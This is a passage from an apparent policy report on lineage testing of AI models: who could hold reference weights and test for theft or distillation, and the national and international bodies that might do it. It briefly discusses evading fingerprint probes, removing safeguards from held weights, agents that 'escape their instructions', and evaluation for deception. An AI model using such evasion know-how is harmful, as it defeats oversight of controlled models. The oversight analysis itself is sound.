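OpenAI and Anthropic have both publicised distillation, which is only weak evidence that either would report the theft of a model's weights. A developer that reports a theft would take some of the blame because of its own security, whereas it can blame distillation on somebody else. If the law controls the weights, the developer might also face a penalty for losing them. It could avoid both the blame and the penalty by never running the test, and nobody else would have the material to run it.

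A developer may also refuse or delay when a government asks for a test, perhaps because the suspect product belongs to a large customer or an investor, or because the developer objects to the control itself. It could cite cost, trade secrets or a pending lawsuit while the product's operator retrained the model or withdrew it. A foreign government would be in a worse position because it may have no legal authority over the developer.

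The conflict is strongest when the developer is the suspect. If regulators believe that a company sold a foreign customer a small model compressed from a controlled one, the company wants the test to find nothing. A commitment would stop it from substituting another model for the original, but it could still choose probes that it knows the two models answer differently.

OpenAI's response to the July break-in at Hugging Face is a partial parallel. The company investigated its own models' conduct, published a technical report, and says it worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of events. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, documented the incident separately with another research group, Redwood Research. A company can evidently investigate itself and publish embarrassing findings. But Hugging Face had already announced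 the intrusion and was looking for the culprit, whereas a secret sale of a controlled derivative might leave no victim to report it.

### Losing the reference

Testing a model years later requires the original, which the developer might no longer have. Storing 2 terabytes costs a few hundred dollars a year at ordinary cloud prices, so saving money is a poor reason to delete a model. A developer has more reason to delete it out of fear of liability, since the file could be evidence against its owner.

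Bankruptcy and sale are harder to prevent. A bankrupt developer's creditors would want to sell the weights, and the highest bidder might be a company that the control was meant to exclude. In an ordinary takeover, the file would probably survive, but the new owner might not want to test its own partners' products. The staff who knew how to run an old model could also leave, and the developer would then lose much of the skill that made it a good tester.

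### What the remedies would fix

The table compares four possible remedies for these conflicts. The judgements are inferences, because nobody has applied any of these remedies to a lineage test on a controlled model.

| Remedy | Accusing a rival | Hiding a theft | Refusing a government | Judging itself | Losing the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second laboratory repeats the test | Large improvement | No effect | No effect | Some improvement, if it can question the original | No effect |
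| Evaluators work inside the company | Some improvement | Some improvement | Little effect | Some improvement | Little effect |
| Outside auditors check the records | Some improvement | Some improvement, if they see security records | No effect | Some improvement | Early warning only |
| Binding retention, with regular proof | No effect | No effect | No effect | Protects the evidence | Exposes deletion, but doesn't prevent it |

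As the third conflict shows, a government that wants a test needs the legal power to order one and set a deadline. Even that power would be of little use to a foreign state.

A second laboratory checking the developer's result should choose its own comparison models, run its own tests on the suspect and use new questions. If an unrelated model happens to answer a set of 40 questions as the original does, a laboratory that reuses the set will repeat the mistake. The second laboratory can find new questions by sending candidates to the original, which stays on the developer's machines. Better still, a third party could give the laboratory the suspect, some known derivatives and some unrelated models under code numbers, so that it doesn't know which one the developer has accused.

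A rival American developer would have the skill to check the result, but might share the accuser's interest in it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Moonshot, so neither would be a convincing check on the other. A university group would be a better choice. Either way, the second laboratory becomes involved only after the developer has decided to report something.

**Evaluators inside the company.** Embedded evaluators could see what the developer leaves out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed them in September 2026, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. Six researchers received work laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic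 grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

The terms on publication are fairly strong. METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic has given up the right to block publication, but can ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, including customer data and details of model architecture. METR can then say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified.

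Those two exceptions would matter a great deal in a lineage dispute, because the evidence of distillation is largely customer data and measurements of a model's weights can reveal its architecture. METR could tell the public that an accusation was sound but might be unable to show why. It would also have to take on lineage testing, with six people already responsible for a wide range of risks.

Some evaluators are closer to the company than others. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the developer they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. It has chosen the consulting company Accenture as an evaluator and will fund its work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies have run a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open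 letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but an accused rival could reasonably object to it as a referee.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had pledged. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that evaluators who see only the final version of a model miss risks that arise earlier, while the company is using it internally. The difference in access would also matter for lineage, because evaluators who see only the final version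 could miss an internal version that a thief took or the developer passed on. Apollo was hoping to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, but its argument still holds.

An outside auditor visits less often and sees less, but could require the developer to log every lineage test before running it. That would deal with selective reporting, because the authority could then see the tests that found nothing. An auditor could also check security records for signs of theft.

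Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord is voluntary, and Tom's Guide notes that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public. None of the Chinese companies accused of distillation signed it. An auditor working under the accord could check the accuser's logs, but not the training data that would show whether distillation took place, because the accused company holds that data.

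State law does little to fill the gap. California's 2025 frontier AI act requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but doesn't require them to hire an auditor. It also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the theft of a model's weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. A developer could therefore have a controlled model stolen and not have to report it as a critical safety incident.

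**Binding retention.** Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It made the promise for other reasons, but the preserved weights would also be useful for lineage testing. Outsiders can't currently check whether Anthropic is keeping the promise, which doesn't cover the period after a bankruptcy.

Cryptography can solve the first problem. The developer divides the file into small blocks and publishes a commitment that covers them all. From time to time, an inspector names some blocks at random, and the developer has to produce them promptly and show that they belong to the committed file. If a fraction f of the blocks is missing and the inspector asks for c of them, the chance of discovering the loss is

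1 − (1 − f)^c

If 1% of the file is missing, checking 460 blocks gives the inspector a 99% chance of detecting the loss. With 4-kilobyte blocks, the inspector would read less than 2 megabytes of a 2-terabyte model. The check would probably miss the loss of a single block, so practical schemes first add extra data that lets the developer rebuild small losses. In some versions, the developer answers with a short mathematical proof instead of the blocks, and the inspector never sees any weights.

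The proof depends on the original registration being correct, since a developer could preserve the wrong file. The commitment should also cover the training-order record and the intermediate copies. Otherwise, the developer could keep the weights but delete the material needed for the most distinctive tests. A law could require anyone who buys the company to take over these duties. If the proofs stopped arriving after a bankruptcy, though, the authority would know something was wrong but would have no other copy to test with.

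## A national testing institute as keeper and tester

A government institute with its own copy of a controlled model could test a suspect product even if the developer had gone bankrupt, changed hands or refused to help. Several governments already run institutes that test advanced models before release. But their access is mostly temporary, and no known public document shows that any of them keeps a closed model's weights.

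### What the American centre receives

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In autumn 2026 the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, bringing the total to five developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

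NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give the centre versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that evaluators can measure abilities that safeguards would hide in the public version. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies can take part.

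Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), opened a second route in June. It told officials to design a voluntary framework to give the government access to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify, based on their cyber capabilities. A developer can offer access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners. The terms must cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure.

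The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, in charge of the work, not CAISI. They consult several bodies, including NIST. The order creates no power to demand a model or to license its release.

The framework's terms are secret. An official confirmed in early August that it was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House also wouldn't disclose who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

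### Temporary access and custody

Neither NIST's announcement nor the order makes clear whether weights leave the developer. NIST writes that developers "provide" models, which could mean supplying a file or an account on the developer's servers. Testing in classified environments suggests more strongly that the weights do leave, because classified networks normally have no link to the public internet, so the model probably has to run on a machine the government has approved. Even then, the developer could install the model on a cloud company's classified servers and keep the decryption keys, so that the centre could test it without holding a usable copy.

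The order refers only to "access". It doesn't mention weights or copies, or what the government has to return or delete when the 30 days are over.

Suppose an institute gets access to a model for a month, including next-token scores, and somebody steals the model two years later. During that month, the institute could make several sets of Stemma's exam questions, each in less than five minutes, collect a profile for a gallery, and record a few thousand answers for the matching-rate test. After the theft, it could still use this material to screen products. But it couldn't make a fingerprint for a newer test, replace its questions once every set had leaked, or run the original again for a sceptical judge. It would also have no weights to compare with the suspect's, even if a court ordered the suspect to produce them. The terms on use and nondisclosure might also prohibit the institute from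 keeping the answers, since the developer supplied the model for a security evaluation.

The institute might also fingerprint the wrong version. Developers can keep adjusting a model until release, and a version without safeguards may answer differently from the one customers use. A thief could take either, so the institute would need to return to fingerprint the released version and get the same kind of detailed scores for it.

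Custody would need a different kind of agreement, one that lets the institute keep the weights after the evaluation, sets a date for destroying them, limits what the institute may do with them, and names the people who can authorise a run. Neither NIST nor the White House mentions such terms.

Custody would also strain the American centre's budget, which is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. A trillion-weight model needs roughly a dozen accelerators, which would cost about $480,000 at an assumed $40,000 each. Keeping two vetted people on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes at least nine staff working about 40 hours each. At an assumed $150,000 each per year, they would cost $1.35 million annually, or 13.5% of the budget. The centre would also have to pay for a secure building and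 the lineage tests.

### Britain, the European Union and China

The UK set up its AI Security Institute in 2023. Leading developers voluntarily let it test their models before release (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra this way, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Its larger budget would make keeping a reference copy more affordable, but it has no statutory power to demand one.

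The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal power to supervise the developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission request access to a model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". (An API lets one program query another.) A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

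The article doesn't mention weights. "Further appropriate technical means" is broad enough for the Commission to ask for them, although a developer would probably contest the request. The Commission can use this power only to check compliance with the Act or to investigate systemic risks, and nothing in the article entitles it to keep a copy afterwards. The article would be hard to apply to a lineage test requested by another country's export authority.

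China's internet regulator requires security assessments for many generative AI services offered to the public. Under rules from 2023, companies must explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors and give them the technical and data support they need. The rules don't mention weights explicitly, but that wording could cover them. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in 2025 as the country's counterpart to the Western institutes, is a network of existing research bodies rather than a single laboratory with secure storage.

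| Body | Basis for access | Power to compel access | Public evidence that it keeps closed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US centre | Agreements with five developers | None | None known |
| UK institute | Voluntary cooperation | None | None known |
| EU AI Office | The AI Act | Yes, for compliance and systemic risk | None known |
| Chinese regulators | Rules on public AI services | Yes, for services within the rules | None known |

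### What a state can bring to the test

A developer can query a rival's product but can't demand its weights. A state can often get them through a court order or as a condition of a licence, if the rival is within its jurisdiction. The institute could then use the stronger test, Zhu and colleagues' comparison of weights. It could keep both companies' files on an isolated machine in a government building, and neither company would see the other's.

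This is the best argument for a national institute, although the power belongs to the state, and CAISI would need a court, a prosecutor or the export-licensing bureau to order the handover. The power is also weakest against a company abroad that has no American business to lose, which is the case where export controls most depend on it.

An institute that works with several developers could also more easily get rival closed models for comparison. CAISI already has agreements with five of the companies that would supply them. It could, for example, collect questions that Claude gets wrong and discard any on which OpenAI's, Google's or xAI's models make the same mistake. The current agreements are for security evaluations, so the developers would have to consent to this new use.

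A state can also have its police and intelligence agencies investigate questions that a match doesn't answer, such as who moved a file and when. Its top-secret facilities could help protect a reference copy, though the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

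A national testing institute sells no models, so it gains no customers when a company loses a case. It also has less reason than the developer to hide that a model was stolen from the developer's servers. But if the leak came from the institute's own copy, it would have a strong reason to look for another explanation.

### Where the state is an interested party

A government can have a stake in a test's result even if it doesn't compete with AI companies. For instance, the White House has publicly accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. If CAISI tested that accusation now, it could confirm what its superiors had already said or embarrass them. A finding of no match would be far more credible than a match, because it would go against the government's interest.

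The tester and the enforcer would also belong to the same department, since NIST and the export-licensing bureau both answer to the Commerce secretary. Even if nobody falsified a result, a bureau under pressure to make a case could skew the testing by sending NIST one suspect model after another until one matched, or by rushing NIST into using whatever comparison models were at hand.

An accused foreign company could point out that the official charged with keeping American AI ahead also oversees intelligence on foreign developers and works with the prosecutors. That official is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force. President Trump announced the force in October to coordinate the government's work and keep America in the lead, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Engadget's *DOJ just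 launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the Justice Department set up a task force in November to protect American AI from foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, and said it would work with Clayton.

**Other uses for the weights.** An intelligence agency might want a reference copy for purposes other than checking lineage. With the weights, it could run the model unmonitored, remove the remaining safeguards, or look for inputs that make other copies misbehave. No public report describes an agency using evaluation access in this way. But National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed three days after the executive order, directs agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. Agencies would be tempted to use a copy the government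 already held.

The order calls for restrictions on use, but it also states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government. A developer would therefore need a separate contract to have much hope of a remedy. Even with a contract, the developer might never learn of a breach inside a classified network.

**Political direction.** CAISI's recent history gives little reassurance about its independence. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that officials could alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring it more prominence and money. Both could be right, since a better-funded centre would still be a poor choice as tester if its findings needed political approval.

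The centre also lacks stable leadership. Its director lost his job in April within days of being hired, his successor resigned after a few months, and in November NIST's head was filling in. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why. It has still published advice to companies, which is less likely to upset anyone than a finding about a named product. On 16 October it joined the NSA and CISA in publishing ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their instructions, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes.

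A testing institute without legal powers depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests. A developer that resented a finding could withhold its next model. The Congressional Research Service lists refusal by major developers among the order's possible gaps. This dependence could bias a lineage test towards the developer that supplied the reference, especially when the accused is a foreign company that supplies nothing.

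The institute may need the industry's skills as well as its models. CAISI worked with the company Scale AI on DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions that Scale has run on roughly 30 models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Such partnerships are sensible for a small agency. But if an institute couldn't run a trillion-weight model without the developer's engineers, the developer would still be helping to run the test, and an accused rival would be right to object.

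### What allies will share

Relying on the UK institute to check an American finding or hold a second reference could easily fail, as events in September 2026 showed, even though it looks like the obvious candidate.

Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the UK institute until the US government had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* identifies Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. According to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Stan says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director.

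The American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. The official described this as existing policy for every new frontier model, justified "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute, saying that the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that the company was working with the government to widen access. Anthropic didn't explain the decision further, so the request may not have been the only reason.

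This was a request about the order of testing, not a permanent ban. The UK institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, and its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that its relationships still allowed it to test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps". The British government insisted it was working closely with Washington. But the dispute was only about temporary access to question a model. If the US government wants to go first even for that, it would presumably be much more reluctant to let an ally keep the weights for years.

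A British check would therefore probably depend on American permission when the two governments were most likely to disagree. The US could send its test questions and the expected answers, which would reveal very little about the model. The UK institute could then put the questions to the suspect model and choose its own comparison models, but it couldn't confirm that the expected answers came from the controlled model or look for new questions.

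A better compromise would leave the model in the US and let the British testers submit their own candidate questions. An American custodian would run them and return only the scores for A, B, C and D. The British testers would have a fingerprint the Americans hadn't chosen. They would still have to trust the Americans to run the right file, unless they could inspect the machine or compare its file with the dated commitment.

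### What would make a finding believable

A developer that deposited its model would want assurance that the institute could neither lose it nor use it for another purpose. The developer could ask for a log of every time someone opened the file, an outside inspector to check the log, and a contract that set damages for misuse. An accused developer would instead need to see its own product's answers, the rule for choosing the comparison models, and how many other products the institute had tested before finding a match.

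A court would need an error rate that applied to the case. Suppose an institute runs its test on n unrelated models, without its staff knowing which are which, and finds no false match. It can then be 95% confident that

true false-match rate < 3/n (approximately)

The institute would need about 300 such trials without a mistake to claim an error rate below 1%. There aren't 300 independent leading closed models, so most of the trials would have to use smaller open models, and a good defence lawyer would ask whether the result applies to the leading closed ones.

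In an American criminal trial, prosecutors couldn't rely on the institute's certificate alone. The Supreme Court held in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009) that a defendant has the right to question the analyst behind a forensic report. The analyst might have to explain in public how the institute obtained the original's answers, which would be a problem if both the model and the facility are secret. Judges can allow summaries of classified evidence, but the defence couldn't use a summary to rerun the test.

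Many export cases would never reach a trial. American law exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules for judicial review of government agencies, so a company refused a licence would have limited ways to contest the science. The institute's procedures would have to provide much of the protection that a defendant gets from a court.

A foreign government would be the hardest to convince. It would want a commitment to the original model made before the dispute, and it would want its own scientists present when the original answers questions they have chosen. Letting foreign scientists question the model could breach a control, because it would count as an export under the reasoning of the June letters.

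A government could separate the institute from enforcement by moving it out of the department that issues licences, giving its director a fixed term, and funding it through a separate budget line. The National Academy of Sciences recommended a similar separation in 2009, when it reviewed American crime laboratories and advised removing public laboratories from the administrative control of police or prosecutors. Separation would help most with pressure from an enforcement bureau, and it should reassure domestic companies and courts. It would reassure a foreign government less, since an independent American agency would still depend on Congress for money and on the intelligence agencies for much of its security.

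**Published methods.** The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence. If a laboratory worked in secret, others would have to accept its report of a match on that kind of faith. But an institute can't publish its probes without helping operators evade them. Scale's head of policy argued similarly that DualChem's data should stay private because models learn to do well on tests that circulate widely.

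The institute could publish its procedure, threshold, error rates and number of completed tests, and keep the probes secret until a case was over. A dated commitment would prove that it hadn't changed the probes in the meantime. This is probably the cheapest safeguard, and the American centre could adopt it without new legislation. It would expose selective reporting and badly chosen thresholds, but outsiders still couldn't tell whether the reference was genuine.

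A regulator that screened 1,000 products with Stemma might get nine true matches and ten false ones. If a second institute retests all 19 with an equally accurate method whose errors are independent of Stemma's, it should confirm about eight of the true matches and probably clear all ten false ones. If half of the false matches recur because both tests relied on similar comparison models, about five products would remain wrongly flagged.

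Of the three safeguards, only having a second institute repeat the test could show that the first had used the wrong reference, and only if the second could examine the original. Within one country, a university laboratory with security clearance could repeat the test. If an institute abroad repeated it, the institute's country would matter as much as its skill. A Chinese ministry would have little reason to treat a British institute as independent if it confirmed an American accusation, and American officials would be just as suspicious if a Chinese institute claimed that an American product descended from a controlled Chinese model.

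## An international body as keeper and tester

A Chinese ministry that distrusts an American or British finding might accept one from a body that China helps to run. No such body exists for AI. In *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, Accascina (2026) points out that no multilateral organisation has technical staff who can examine an AI laboratory's work, although Britain and the United States both test leading models before release. He asks why the other 191 UN member states shouldn't have the same assurance.

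### What the verification proposals would hold

Researchers have proposed several ways to check that states keep to an agreement on AI, but none is known to include a registry for lineage tests.

The closest proposal is the model registry described in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025). This database would record each model's fingerprint, creator, test results and the computing power used to train it, including the power used for any earlier models it was built from. One purpose is to recognise a model later. But the fingerprint seems to have a narrower use than in a lineage test. The paper suggests using it to show that a particular chip has a particular model loaded, which requires an exact match, so a fine-tuned copy would presumably count as a different model. The record of earlier models would be more useful in a dispute about descent,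 because a tester could check whether the declared parents were the real ones.

Harack and colleagues leave open where the registry would be. They also take no position on whether an international institution is desirable, though they think institutions help most when three or more states have to follow complicated procedures together.

Other proposals focus on what computers are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six layers of checking: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers ways to locate chips, rule out large training runs, and make sure that an evaluator tests the same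 model that a country has trained or deployed. These checks could help a custodian confirm that a state had deposited the right model, but they wouldn't show that a product sold elsewhere descends from it.

The most detailed institutional design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, in which a technical body would coordinate the checks.

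A country would have to report any training run above 10^22 operations before starting it, give that body's staff supervised access to the code and data, and hand over copies of the model on request, including the finished version. Inspectors couldn't take data or storage devices away themselves. The article on training leaves the details of this monitoring to an annex and sets no limit on how long the body could keep a model.

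The body would probably receive few of the models that governments now worry about. The draft bans new training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the 2025 American export rule, but it allows countries to train existing models further with up to 10^23 operations. If the body asked for the result of such a run, it could obtain a close descendant of a leading model.

The United States and China would control the body as the first two members of its executive council. The council would appoint the director-general, could dismiss them, and would approve inspections of suspected violations. It could act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. If a test linked a Chinese product to a controlled American model, China could block the inspection that might settle the matter.

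A related draft, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spreads control more widely. Under Article III, a conference of all member states elects the council. Under Article XIII, the agency's own officials test models at the agency's facilities or at monitored computing sites. Member states may receive a summary of the results, but they can't access a model they didn't train unless its owner agrees. The same rule would suit a lineage tester, because it lets states learn the result without getting the model.

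None of these designs is close to adoption. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the website's version, calls itself illustrative and says its writers are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) uses the institute's agreement as its example but leaves the design of the inspecting body open as a political question. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still acknowledged, in the conference version of their draft published in July, that the political will for it doesn't exist.

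### The organisations that exist now

The nearest thing to an international AI tester is a network of national institutes. Its ten founding members, which included the United States, Britain, the European Union and Japan but not China, launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The network has no laboratory or inspectors of its own, but its members run joint tests to make their methods comparable. The first test used Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download from Meta, so nobody had to share a secret model. The network could compare its members' skill at lineage testing in the same way, but it would need a new agreement to hold controlled material.

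The United States and China have held official talks on AI since May 2024, when delegations met in Geneva. The private talks in July 2026 produced no specific Chinese commitments on intellectual-property theft. None of these contacts is known to have led to a joint laboratory or registry.

Existing weapons inspectorates have no authority over AI companies. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 193 member states and published a report in March 2026 on how AI affects its work. But Sofi (2026) notes in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* that the OPCW can't make a private company submit test results. The inspectorates' methods are still worth studying because inspectors already compare suspicious material with references in disputes between hostile governments.

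### Coded samples in nuclear inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, according to AMC Insights (2026). Some of this work involves looking for microscopic traces of undeclared activity:

1. Inspectors wipe surfaces in a facility with clean cotton cloths, taking several wipes from the same place.
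2. The agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, gives the samples code numbers and screens them for radioactivity.
3. The agency sends some of the wipes to a network of outside laboratories, most of which belong to member states, and keeps others in reserve.
4. The laboratories measure the mix of uranium or plutonium isotopes, sometimes in single particles, without knowing which facility a sample came from.
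5. The agency's own analysts match the results to the codes and compare them with what the country has declared.

A laboratory that wanted to incriminate a rival country wouldn't know which sample to falsify, and a second laboratory testing a wipe from the same spot could contradict its result. The agency also mixes in samples whose contents it already knows.

An international lineage tester could use this procedure. It would question the suspect product and nine others, remove their names, and send all ten sets of answers to two laboratories along with the original model's expected answers. A dishonest laboratory that picked one set at random and called it a match would have a one in ten chance of incriminating the suspect. Two such laboratories acting separately would have a one in 100 chance of both incriminating it.

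Code numbers hide the identity of a model less well than that of a uranium particle. If the suspect product is on public sale, a laboratory can put the same questions to every likely candidate and see which one's answers match. Hu and colleagues' gallery of response profiles is designed for this kind of identification. The international body could withhold the questions and send only the replies, in shuffled order. The laboratory could then count the matches between two lists of letters, but it could not judge whether the questions were any good.

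The IAEA has also used reference material to trace where something came from. In 2003 its inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran, which said they had arrived on centrifuge parts bought abroad. To test this explanation, the agency needed similar parts from Pakistan, where the equipment had come from. Pakistan had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had no duty under it to help, so the test depended on its choosing to cooperate. It supplied components in 2005, and the agency concluded that the results tended to support Iran's explanation for most of the particles, which cleared Iran of part of the suspicion.

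Pakistan could lend its parts and get them back, but a borrower of a model's weights can copy them, return the drive and still have the model. Copying also undermines the agency's most basic method, weighing and counting. Stealing uranium from a store leaves less of it there, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing.

The agency does keep a large stock of its own nuclear material, a reserve of low-enriched uranium at a plant in Kazakhstan. This uranium is meant as fuel for power stations and would have to be enriched much further before anyone could make a weapon from it. Someone who stole a reference copy of a model could use it without further processing, as long as they had enough chips to run it.

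### Shared spectra and tested laboratories

Chemical inspectors compare a suspicious chemical's spectrum, a pattern of peaks that helps identify a compound, with reference spectra in the OPCW's database. Laboratories in member states submit most of these spectra, a group of experts checks them, and the organisation's Executive Council approves them for use in inspections. Member states also receive the database, so an accused country can repeat the comparison.

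Sharing a nerve agent's spectrum does little harm. It helps people recognise the agent without telling them how to make it, and nobody can change the spectrum without changing the chemical. A reference copy of a model can't be shared like this, because the copy is the controlled item itself. The risk of sharing a lineage fingerprint falls between these two. Nobody can run a model from Stemma's 40 questions and answers, but an operator who has them can train a product to give different answers.

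The OPCW uses designated laboratories for analysis away from the inspection site. A laboratory must do well in three consecutive proficiency tests to earn this status and keep passing them to retain it. In each test it receives samples whose contents it doesn't know, and it fails if it reports a relevant chemical that isn't there. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse any sample that inspectors send off-site.

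Lineage testers could adopt this system almost unchanged. The organisers would fine-tune, merge and compress some open models, add unrelated ones, and see which laboratories identified the derivatives without wrongly flagging the unrelated models. The tests would not require a controlled model or a treaty. But a laboratory that did well on open models might still make mistakes with a leading closed one.

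In March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury. Britain's defence laboratory identified it as a Novichok, one of a group of agents developed in the Soviet Union, and Britain asked the OPCW to check the finding. OPCW experts collected their own samples, and designated laboratories confirmed the identification but didn't establish who had made or used the chemical.

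Russia continued to deny responsibility. Its foreign minister announced that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of another substance, BZ. The OPCW replied that the laboratory had found a BZ precursor in a control sample, which the OPCW had prepared to check the quality of the laboratory's work.

An international lineage test could run into both problems. A match would show descent without showing who took the model, and an accused government could present a decoy as the real finding. The body could quickly rebut that claim if it had published a dated commitment to the list of decoys before the laboratories started work.

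The closest precedent for a lineage test is a 2017 joint inquiry by the OPCW and the United Nations into a sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. Chemists compared impurities in the sarin with samples of a precursor from the stockpile that Syria had earlier surrendered, which was possible only because those samples still existed. They concluded that the sarin's makers had most likely used precursor from that stockpile, and the inquiry held the Syrian government responsible.

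Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the inquiry's renewal in the Security Council, and the inquiry's mandate ended that November. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia voted against this but had no veto there. Good reference material allowed the inquiry to reach a finding but couldn't keep the inquiry open, so the voting rules of an international body that tests model lineage would matter at least as much as its laboratory.

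### National libraries that answer queries

Investigators use nuclear forensics to work out where seized nuclear material came from. A national nuclear forensics library holds one country's data on the materials it produces, uses or stores, such as their isotopes, their impurities and the dimensions of their fuel pellets. The library stays at home, and other countries send it questions:

1. A laboratory in the country that seized the material measures it.
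2. The government sends selected measurements to countries that might have produced it.
3. Each of those countries compares the measurements with its own library.
4. It replies whether they are consistent with its materials, and may add details.

The IAEA publishes guidance on building these libraries but doesn't collect them. An international group of specialists has held exercises called Galaxy Serpent, in which national teams build mock libraries and decide whether material from an imaginary seizure matches them.

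This arrangement protects each country's secrets but has no good safeguard against a dishonest reply. A government that has lost bomb material has a motive to deny that a sample matches, and the country asking can't inspect the library to check the answer. A government whose controlled model had leaked would be in the same position.

Seized uranium also stays the same while governments exchange letters, but the operator of an online product can retrain the model behind it within days. A body that handled lineage queries would therefore need to record the suspect model's answers before it contacted anyone.

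Laboratories can also often use radioactive decay to work out when uranium was last purified. Model weights contain no comparable record of their age, and most lineage tests give the same score whichever of two models came first. The accused company could therefore claim that the controlled model was derived from its own, so the two developers' dated commitments would be essential evidence.

### Who would believe an international finding

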